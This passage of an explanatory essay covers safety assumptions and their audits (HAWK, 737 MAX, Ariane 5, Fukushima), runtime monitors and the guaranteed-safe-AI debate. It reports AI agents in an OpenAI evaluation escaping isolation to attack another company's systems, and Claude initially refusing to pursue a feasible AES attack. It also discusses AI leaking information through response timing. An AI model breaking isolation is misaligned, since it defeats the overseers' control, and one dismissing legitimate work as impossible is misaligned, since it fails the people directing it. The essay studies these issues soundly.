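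That last condition is easy to break. Suppose the true rate is 1.5 injuries per 1,000 shifts, and the factory retrains its staff and restarts the count after every injury. A single run of 3,000 shifts would pass without an injury only about 1% of the time. But even if the retraining doesn't lower the injury rate, the factory will reach 3,000 clean shifts in a row after about 60,000 shifts on average.

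Engineers can apply the rule of three without stating these conditions, but the proof about the robot arm requires a figure for the sensor's error. Formal methods therefore require engineers to write down at least some of their assumptions, which advocates of applying such proofs to AI consider an advantage.

Once the figure is written down, an outsider who knows about sensors can dispute it without following the proof, and a technician can test it separately. The controller takes 360,000 readings an hour, so errors show up much sooner than injuries do, although consecutive readings are far from independent. The factory can also make somebody responsible for the figure and have them recheck it when the factory buys a different sensor.

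### Auditing the robot arm

An *assumption audit* is a systematic attempt to list, check and challenge the assumptions behind a safety argument. Engineers often start from an *assurance case*, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines as a structured hierarchy of claims that a system meets its requirements. Arguments connect each claim to smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest ones. For the arm, the main claim is that the hand never reaches 1 metre per second. The argument is the proof, which relies on smaller claims about the sensor, the motors and the brake.

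The auditor then looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step might fail.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings are within 0.02 m/s of the true speed | Bench tests of the sensor | The sensor can slip on its shaft | Add a second sensor elsewhere and stop if the two disagree |
| The motors add at most 0.05 m/s between readings | Bench tests of the motors | If a motor loses power, the arm falls | Allow for a gain of 0.15 m/s and brake at 0.83 |
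| The brake acts at once | Tests of a new brake | Brake pads wear | Test the brake every month |

The second claim is true but doesn't support the argument. The motors add at most 0.05 metres per second, but gravity adds about 0.1 to a freely falling hand in the 10 milliseconds between readings. A hand moving at just under 0.92 could therefore exceed 1 metre per second before the next reading.

The auditor can also work out how wrong each figure would have to be to break the guarantee. With the brake set at 0.9, the proof holds as long as the sensor error and the speed gained between readings add up to no more than 0.1. The sensor error could grow from 0.02 to 0.05 without breaking the guarantee, but a sensor that slips and reads half the true speed would be off by 0.9 when the brake acts. An auditor with little time should start with the assumptions that could plausibly fail by more than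 their margin.

Defeaters challenge claims that are already on the list. A *hazard analysis* starts from the harm instead, so it can turn up claims that nobody has listed. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. The analyst:

1. lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them
2. draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people
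3. asks how each command could be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon
4. looks for things that could cause a dangerous command, or stop a safe one from working.

Asking what happens when the arm's brake *does* act reveals a new hazard. The brake could lock the arm while the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table. The arm would then meet its specification, because its speed is zero. No test of the sensor or the motors would have shown that the specification was incomplete.

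Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that many of the worst recent failures came from unexpected interactions between components that were each working as required. Often the engineers had drawn the system's boundary too narrowly and left out the people and organisations around it. The paper cites Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

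A hazard analysis can still miss things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on risk assessment calls this *completeness uncertainty* and treats it separately from uncertainty about the numbers and about the model. The guidance distinguishes omissions the analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from a known omission, such as a forklift hitting the robot arm. They can't calculate the risk from an unknown one, so the guidance relies on safety margins and *defence in depth*, several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same assumptions. For example, padding on the robot's hand would make injuries less severe whatever made the hand move too fast.

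### HAWK's published assumptions

Cryptographers publish their assumptions so that others will attack them. HAWK, a *digital signature* scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures show that a message comes from a particular sender. HAWK takes a very regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, called a *lattice*, and disguises it. Anyone can see the disguised grid, but only the owner of the secret key knows how to line it up with the original.

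One written assumption was that forgers who had collected many short arrows between points of the grid could not find another short arrow, except by a trivial transformation such as reversing one they already had. The designers therefore had to list the trivial transformations. Van Gent and Pulles report in *HAWK* that Luo and colleagues found one in 2024 that was missing from the list. This broke the assumption as written, and the designers added the new transformation.

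Van Gent and Pulles then proved that anyone who found one more such symmetry could recover the secret key by solving a lattice problem of at most half the size. They saw this as evidence that further symmetries are hard to find, but conceded that the key might instead be easier to recover than people thought.

The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers to attack the candidate digital signature schemes and look for errors in their specifications and proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

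In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry that two rounds of expert review over two years had missed. The model, working with one researcher who was not an expert on lattices, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, calculate that the attack reduces the work of recovering a key for one proposed version of HAWK from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. That is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far more than any computer can perform. They also used the attack to recover keys for a smaller version in a few hours on one server.

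Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. Nobody had deployed it. Doubling the key length would have restored HAWK's security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

Publishing the assumptions helped, because the proof by van Gent and Pulles showed attackers what to look for, and Mythos's attack uses their method for its last step. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that the attack's other ingredients were also well known and that anyone could check the result by running the code. The weakness would probably have been found soon anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four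 earlier attacks that came very close, and the article adds that a human reached similar results later that week.

Another written claim about HAWK proved false. The designers had stated that HAWK had certain extra security properties without a standard additional step. Dao (2026) refuted this in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* with an attack that works because HAWK's reference program barely checks whether a public key is valid.

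The two years of review were evidence for HAWK because people tried to break its assumptions and failed, even though HAWK turned out to be weaker than its designers had claimed. Writing an assumption down adds very little evidence if nobody with the right skills has tried to break it.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing also wrote its assumptions down. Its 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

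*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions that Boeing used when it assessed an unwanted activation of MCAS, including that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA was in the best position to challenge them because it had to approve the design, but it had already accepted similar ones.

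Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this was one reason Boeing rated the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. In an email that November, an employee asked whether the risk rating should be raised, Fortune (2020) reports. Six internal reports mentioned the slow response, according to CBS News, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

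Boeing tested how pilots would react, but gave them an easier problem than the one pilots later faced. In the simulator, it moved the *stabiliser*, the part of the tail that tilts the plane up or down, without simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The day before the first crash, the same fault occurred on the same plane, and the crew landed safely. According to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told them what to do.

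Writing down the assumptions did not prevent the crashes, but it let the NTSB see afterwards which ones had failed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers re-examine those assumptions for every other type of airliner certified in the US.

### A number that was safe on Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance unit had shut down because a value related to horizontal speed was too large for the software to convert into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. An identical backup unit had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.

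The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values small enough. This was true of Ariane 4, which already used the software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

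The project partners had agreed to this decision, but the source code contained no justification for it. There was so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

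The unit's success on Ariane 4 had made such a test seem less necessary. The accident therefore also illustrates the hidden assumption in relying on a clean record, that future conditions will be like past ones.

### The height of a tsunami

By 2011, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, TEPCO, assumed a maximum tsunami height of about 6 metres. Four of the plant's reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami reached roughly 15 metres there. It flooded the buildings and disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

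The number was in the plant's safety documents, and TEPCO's own engineers challenged it in 2008, when they used a government assessment of earthquake risks to calculate a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers treated this figure as provisional and asked a civil engineering society to study the method before building any new defences. The regulator could have demanded faster action, but it received the 15.7-metre figure only four days before the disaster.

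In these three cases, the people who could have corrected the assumption either lacked information or had a reason to delay. The FAA didn't know about the ten-second response, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find the reasoning about Ariane's variables. TEPCO knew about the 15.7 metres but would have had to pay for the defences. HAWK's attackers, by contrast, had the whole specification and could gain recognition by breaking it.

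An assumption can also be about the safety test. In July 2026, AI agents communicated with one another and attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had intended to isolate them, the independent evaluator METR reported that August.

### How much do reviewers miss?

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often audits work. One way to measure this is to plant flaws in an assurance case and count how many the reviewers find. If they find six out of ten planted flaws and nine real ones, there are probably about 15 real ones in total. This assumes that the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

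Another way to estimate how many flaws remain unfound is to compare the lists of two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30. The two reviewers found 25 between them, so about five remain.

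This estimate requires the reviewers to be independent, like the programs that vote on an output. If some flaws are obvious, both reviewers will find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the reviewers overlook a flaw because of their shared training, the overlap does not indicate that it exists.

Critics of audits also object that people skim long lists and then trust the result because it looks thorough. The Ariane inquiry recommended that reviewers consider the substance of each argument, instead of checking that somebody had carried out the verification. In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed an assurance case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, because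 everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. The completed assurance case gave that hidden assumption more authority.

AI reviewers could help with long lists, since they can examine the last item as carefully as the first. In early experiments, researchers gave language models assurance cases and asked for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported that models found both known and new defeaters for two systems. Later models can do much more, as the attack on HAWK shows.

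But AI reviewers can also accept established views too easily. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher, Claude at first insisted that this was impossible, and the researchers had to push it repeatedly. During the work on HAWK, one AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, and the attack succeeded because a second agent kept working on the idea.

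AI models also produce findings that people have to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. The improved AES attack took Claude about a week to find, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. An AI reviewer might well have suggested that pilots could take ten seconds to respond to MCAS, but testing that would require putting ordinary pilots in a simulator with all the alarms on.

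## Can a running system detect that its model is wrong?

Auditors examine assumptions before a machine goes into use, but the machine can also test some of them while it runs. The robot arm's controller already reads the hand's speed 100 times a second, so a few more lines of code could compare each rise in speed with the rise that the model allows. A *runtime monitor*, the standard engineering answer to the model–reality gap, compares a running system with its model and triggers a fallback when they disagree. It can check whether everything the real arm has done so far fits the model, although nobody can prove that everything the arm could do would fit.

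### A simple controller in reserve

The idea grew out of the *simplex architecture* from the 1990s, in which a complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combination as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane's normal flight-control software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its second controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the older rules can keep it stable.

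A simplex monitor only has to predict whether a command would take the machine out of the range that the simple controller can handle, not whether the command is a good one. It therefore works whatever is wrong with the complex controller, including bugs nobody has imagined, as long as the fault can't corrupt the simple controller or stop it from running on time.

But engineers calculate that range from a model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can change how the machine moves, so the range and the fallback may both be wrong. Their version also estimates how far the real motion departs from the model, and switches to a more robust fallback when the estimate gets too large. For example, it can handle a cart whose damaged wheels have more friction. The guarantee still requires a known limit on the effect of the damage, a minimum time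 between failures, and working sensors and motors.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the safety proof itself. They start with a *hybrid model*, which combines a controller's separate decisions with equations for continuous motion. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. If the tank's maximum level is m, the current level is x and the controller acts at least every ε seconds, the controller may choose any inflow up to:

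(m − x)/ε

At that rate the tank is exactly full when the controller next acts, so it never overflows. The proof assumes that the level changes only by the chosen flow multiplied by the time elapsed.

The monitor checks whether the model allows the step between the last two measurements, because waiting for an overflow would be too late. If the tank started at a safe level and the model allows every step so far, the steps together form one possible run of the model. The proof covers every run, so it applies to the real tank and shows that the tank is safe for as long as the check passes.

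ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A *model monitor* compares the latest measurements with the model, as above.
- A *controller monitor* checks each command before the machine carries it out.
- A *prediction monitor* checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the physics differed from the model by up to a declared amount.

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from simplex monitors partly because a theorem prover derives its formulas and partly because it checks the whole model, including the physics. Deriving the formulas this way helps because people easily make mistakes when they write such checks by hand. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tried it on ordinary robot hardware. The monitors still have to check whether the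 physical model is faithful.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that acted every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller ordered an inflow that was too high. The controller monitor rejected the order, and the fallback drained the tank. At 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 per second began. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the level was 0.1 higher than it should have been. There was still room in the tank, so the fallback kept it from overflowing. A large enough inflow would have filled the tank before the monitor's next check.

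### A car on ice

Suppose that a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to stop before an obstacle. If its brakes reduce its speed by B metres per second every second, a car at speed v needs this distance to stop:

v²/(2B)

The engineer assumes B is at least 8, which gives a stopping distance of at most 25 metres. The controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres, so it must brake if the car is less than 27 metres away. Suppose the car starts braking at 26 metres. The monitor then compares the measured speed with the model's prediction every 0.1 seconds and tolerates a difference of 0.1 metres per second, because the speedometer isn't perfect.

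| Real value of B | Speed after 0.1 s (model: 19.2 m/s or less) | Distance needed to stop | Alarm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.2 m/s | 25 m | None | Stops 1 m before the obstacle |
| 7.5 | 19.25 m/s | 26.7 m | None | Hits it at 3.2 m/s |
| 2 (ice) | 19.8 m/s | 100 m | After 0.1 s | Hits it at 17.2 m/s |

*The braking example, with invented values for the brakes.*

On ice, the monitor detects the false assumption at its first check, 1.3 seconds before impact, but the car has 24 metres left and needs 98 to stop. The fallback for an imminent collision is to brake, which the car is already doing.

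The monitor never detects the slightly weak brakes, because the speed is only 0.05 metres per second too high at each check, which is within the tolerance. The engineer can fix this by proving safety for every deviation the monitor tolerates. A difference of 0.1 metres per second every 0.1 seconds is equivalent to reducing B from 8 to 7, so the proof has to allow 28.6 metres for stopping instead of 25. Mitsch and Platzer likewise include sensor errors and small disturbances in the model, so that the monitor doesn't trigger the fallback all the time and the proof still holds when the monitor raises no alarm.

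The car has to test its brakes sooner to get a useful warning about ice. If it braked hard for 0.1 seconds at 110 metres, the monitor would detect the problem with 108 metres left, and the car could stop in 98 metres. But if the ice covered only the last 26 metres, the test would pass because the road was still dry there. The engineer could instead assume a worst case of B = 2, but the car would then have to start braking 100 metres away on dry roads too.

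A prediction monitor requires the same choice, because somebody has to specify how far the physics may depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that without such a limit, no controller can keep the system safe between measurements.

### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives a controller several candidate models to start with, so that it doesn't always have to plan for the worst case. Each candidate has its own safety proof and monitors. The controller learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results (*reinforcement learning*). It drops a candidate as soon as a measurement contradicts it, and may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate.

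In the braking example, the candidate models could be a dry road with B = 8 and an icy one with B = 2. At first the car has to leave enough room to stop on ice. Once a brief test of hard braking shows that B is 8, the car can drop the icy model and drive closer to obstacles. One version of the algorithm favours such experiments because they rule out candidates, but performs them only when they are allowed under every remaining model.

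Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original candidate models is accurate. No measurement contradicts the accurate model, so the learner never drops it, and every action has to satisfy that model's safety conditions. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command. The method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method of theirs had 204 more crashes.

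The unknown factor stayed the same throughout each episode. If a road is dry at first and icy later, neither candidate is accurate for the whole trip, and the car may already have ruled out the icy one by the time it reaches the ice. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates at the start of each stage, which would help only if the ice began there. If measurements contradict every candidate, the basic algorithm as published would allow every action, because no model is left to check actions against. A designer could add an emergency stop, but the proof wouldn't cover it. The candidates are therefore another declared uncertainty set. Monitoring makes a large set less restrictive, because the machine has to plan for every candidate only until it rules some out.

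### Monitors for learned robot policies

Many learned policies have no hybrid model to check. A cloth-folding robot, for example, chooses its movements from camera images, and no short list of equations describes what should happen next. Researchers therefore often build monitors that look for differences from successful runs. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can stop and let a person intervene, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes.

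*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) judges monitors by how often they raise false alarms in successful runs and how early they raise alarms in failing ones. A more sensitive threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining several specialised monitors gives earlier and more reliable warnings than any one of them alone.

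But tests can easily overstate how much these monitors detect. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time is up. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time can then separate failures from successes without any data from the robot. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a timer with FIPER, a monitor that checks for unusual camera images and for uncertainty in the robot's planned movements. Both were scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing scores 0.5.

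| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, a quarter of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 0.97 | 1.00 | Too few runs |

*Balanced accuracy, from Li and colleagues. The last column covers only runs that were still going at that point, for which the clock scores 0.5.*

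On PushT, FIPER caught 98% of the failures but also raised an alarm in 56% of the successful runs. Its scores imply that the alarms in failing runs came about a third of the way through the time limit on average, which would be a useful warning if false alarms were rarer. On a measure that gives earlier alarms higher scores, FIPER did no worse than the clock on any task and clearly better on Stacking and Pretzel, so on those two tasks it detects something besides elapsed time.

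In a separate test with 816 new runs of another policy, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run, which raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. They conclude that no one has yet shown that these monitors give a useful warning when a failure begins, or that acting on the warnings helps.

Learned monitors can also miss failures unlike any in their data. In a test with a real robot and two cups, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those runs ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned. In simulation, a more sensitive version raised alarms sooner on two sets of tasks, but 29–38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7–21% for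 another version. These early alarms may include both real warnings and false alarms in runs that happened to fail later.

### Faulty sensors and imperfect fallbacks

Every monitor depends on its measurements. If the robot arm's speed sensor slips while the arm is at rest and then reads half the true speed, its readings rise by at most half as much as the model allows, so the monitor raises no alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the system's state, but the proof then needs assumptions about the unmeasured part.

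Self-driving cars have a harder version of this problem because they must identify what is on the road from cameras, radar and laser scans. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that checking an action against a faulty picture of the surroundings does no good. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path.

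Monitoring works best when a simple, reliable measurement is enough to tell whether the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position and steer it back, whatever the AI flying it does.

The fallback has to be safe too. A train with a fault can usually stop and wait for repairs, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Even for cars, stopping is not always enough. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests found automatic emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A stationary car can also block an ambulance. Each extra check can itself fail or cause a false alarm, and a false alarm that triggers sudden braking may create a new danger.

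In an open-ended domain, the designers may not know of any safe state to return to. Suppose a home-care robot is lifting someone out of a bath when its monitor raises an alarm. Stopping leaves the person hanging in the air, letting go drops them, and continuing relies on the model that has just proved wrong. The designers could write a special fallback for baths, but they would also need one for every other situation where stopping is dangerous. This is one reason people disagree about whether a system that relies on monitoring can have a safety guarantee in such a domain.

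## Can open-ended environments be modelled well enough for a safety guarantee?

Nobody can list every situation in which the home-care robot would need a special fallback. Some AI researchers still think safety guarantees are possible for many tasks if a separate program checks an AI's plans against a mathematical model of the world before the AI carries them out. Their critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model.

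### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a strategy called "Provably Safe AI" in 2023. As Goldhaber and Omohundro explain in *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a larger group then described a broader family of approaches that includes it, called *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the family by three components:

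- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which works out whether, or with what probability, the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI submits each plan to a *gatekeeper*, which lets through only the plans that pass its checks. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI's neural network, which is usually far too large to analyse.

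In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies only if it falls in an acceptable range.

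The set is for things that engineers can't put a probability on. Suppose a delivery robot meets someone in a corridor. Engineers have measured that its brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, but they don't know how likely the person is to step in front of it. The model can include both the person stepping out and the person staying put, without giving either a probability. The robot hits the person only if they step out and the brakes fail, so the chance of a collision is at most one in 10,000, whatever the person does. An engineer who assumed that 1% of people step out would get one in a million, but that figure would be too low in a school where half the children do.

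This approach applies worst-case analysis to the person and ordinary probability to the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
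|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks at the AI's internal states | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

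*Some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues define.*

A system can combine world models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can report after a finite time how much remains unchecked. But if the world model is at level 1, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, even a level 10 proof would apply only to the simulator and not to the real environment.

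Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then rechecking it, which helps if the recheck can reveal that the model has gone wrong. The value of ε has to come from outside the model, like the reserve that Ord and colleagues recommend.

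### Physics is known, but bodies and societies are not

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies to the main objections, many of them from a critique by Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules for a verifier to use. Society is even harder to model. A real photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms would have to cover whatever its users might do with its replies.

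Even with complete rules, a verifier would need data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is a map that Google researchers made of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

Omohundro answers the first point by arguing that physicists already know the basic laws governing everyday matter, and that the gaps concern things like black holes and the early universe. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider current physics accurate enough for this purpose, but they admit that building and verifying models from the basic laws would take an immense amount of computation. The laws alone also don't determine what state a particular brain is in.

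Omohundro argues more convincingly that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever already exists. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro points out that chip designers already follow rules that make their chips behave predictably. This is convincing for chips, locks and firewalls, but a home-care robot has to deal with human bodies, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

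### Accurate without being exact

Ammann argues that a world model doesn't need complete rules or complete data, as long as it is a sound over-approximation, like the generous cap on the robot arm's motors.

Open-ended environments are easiest to model where individual differences cancel out. Suppose that each of a million households uses either 0 or 2 kilowatts, independently and with equal probability. Their total use will almost always be within 5 megawatts of 1,000 megawatts, although nobody can predict any one household's use. The independence assumption fails if they all switch on their kettles at half-time in a football match, but grid operators can plan for that.

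The approach suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Ammann accepts that it is less suitable when safety depends on what particular individuals do. Ammann also doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular software-testing tool, made a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds argues that the safety problem remains after researchers prove an AI safe according to a world model. They have "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend their time asking directly what could go wrong, and in a reply to Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations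 can be both feasible and non-vacuous.

A *vacuous* model allows so much that no useful plan can pass. Suppose the model for the robot in the corridor also allows someone to burst out of a doorway closer than the robot's stopping distance. Good brakes can't prevent that collision, so the bound rises from one in 10,000 to 1. The model is sound, but only a robot that stays parked can pass. The engineer can make the bound useful again by leaving such people out of the model, but then the guarantee fails if somebody runs out. Better engineering can sometimes avoid this choice, provided somebody has thought of the danger from doors. If the robot slows to walking pace near them and has a soft bumper, a collision might not hurt anyone.

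A safety guarantee is particularly hard to give for a chatbot. If the environment model allows readers to do anything with a reply, any reply could lead to harm, so the chatbot can meet the guarantee only by not replying.

Ammann suggests a way to protect people from manipulation without modelling their minds. If the verifier proves that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI can either give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter on the post extended this into a crude model of human psychology, which assumes that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate anyone, and added a limit on how often people may use the AI. The assumption covers every personality, but nobody knows a safe value for N, and an AI could leak extra information through the time it takes to answer. The restriction also rules out ordinary conversation.

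Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as in the most worrying scenarios, then people can build accurate enough world models. But an AI pursuing a harmful goal needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubted that anyone could build a good enough world model that people can understand, even with vast amounts of AI labour, and thought that making it conservative "doesn't seem to buy much".

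### Does a guarantee need a monitor?

Advocates want to add a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The dispute is partly about what "guarantee" means. A model-based guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so it makes sense to check them, as Mitsch and Platzer's monitors do. Martínez Suñé objects to Dickson's claim that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

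The word "guaranteed" affects how much people trust the result. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on the approach, suggested that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together make society much safer, for example by protecting power grids and water supplies from attack. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of a general-purpose assistant.

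### What a proof about DNA synthesis would cover

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and people worry that someone could use one, with an AI's help, to make a dangerous virus. Both sides in the dispute discuss these machines, but the advocates have described several things to prove.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that checks, for any given genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. The AI's world model would have to describe how molecular structures relate to disease. Dickson replies that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in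 microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does.

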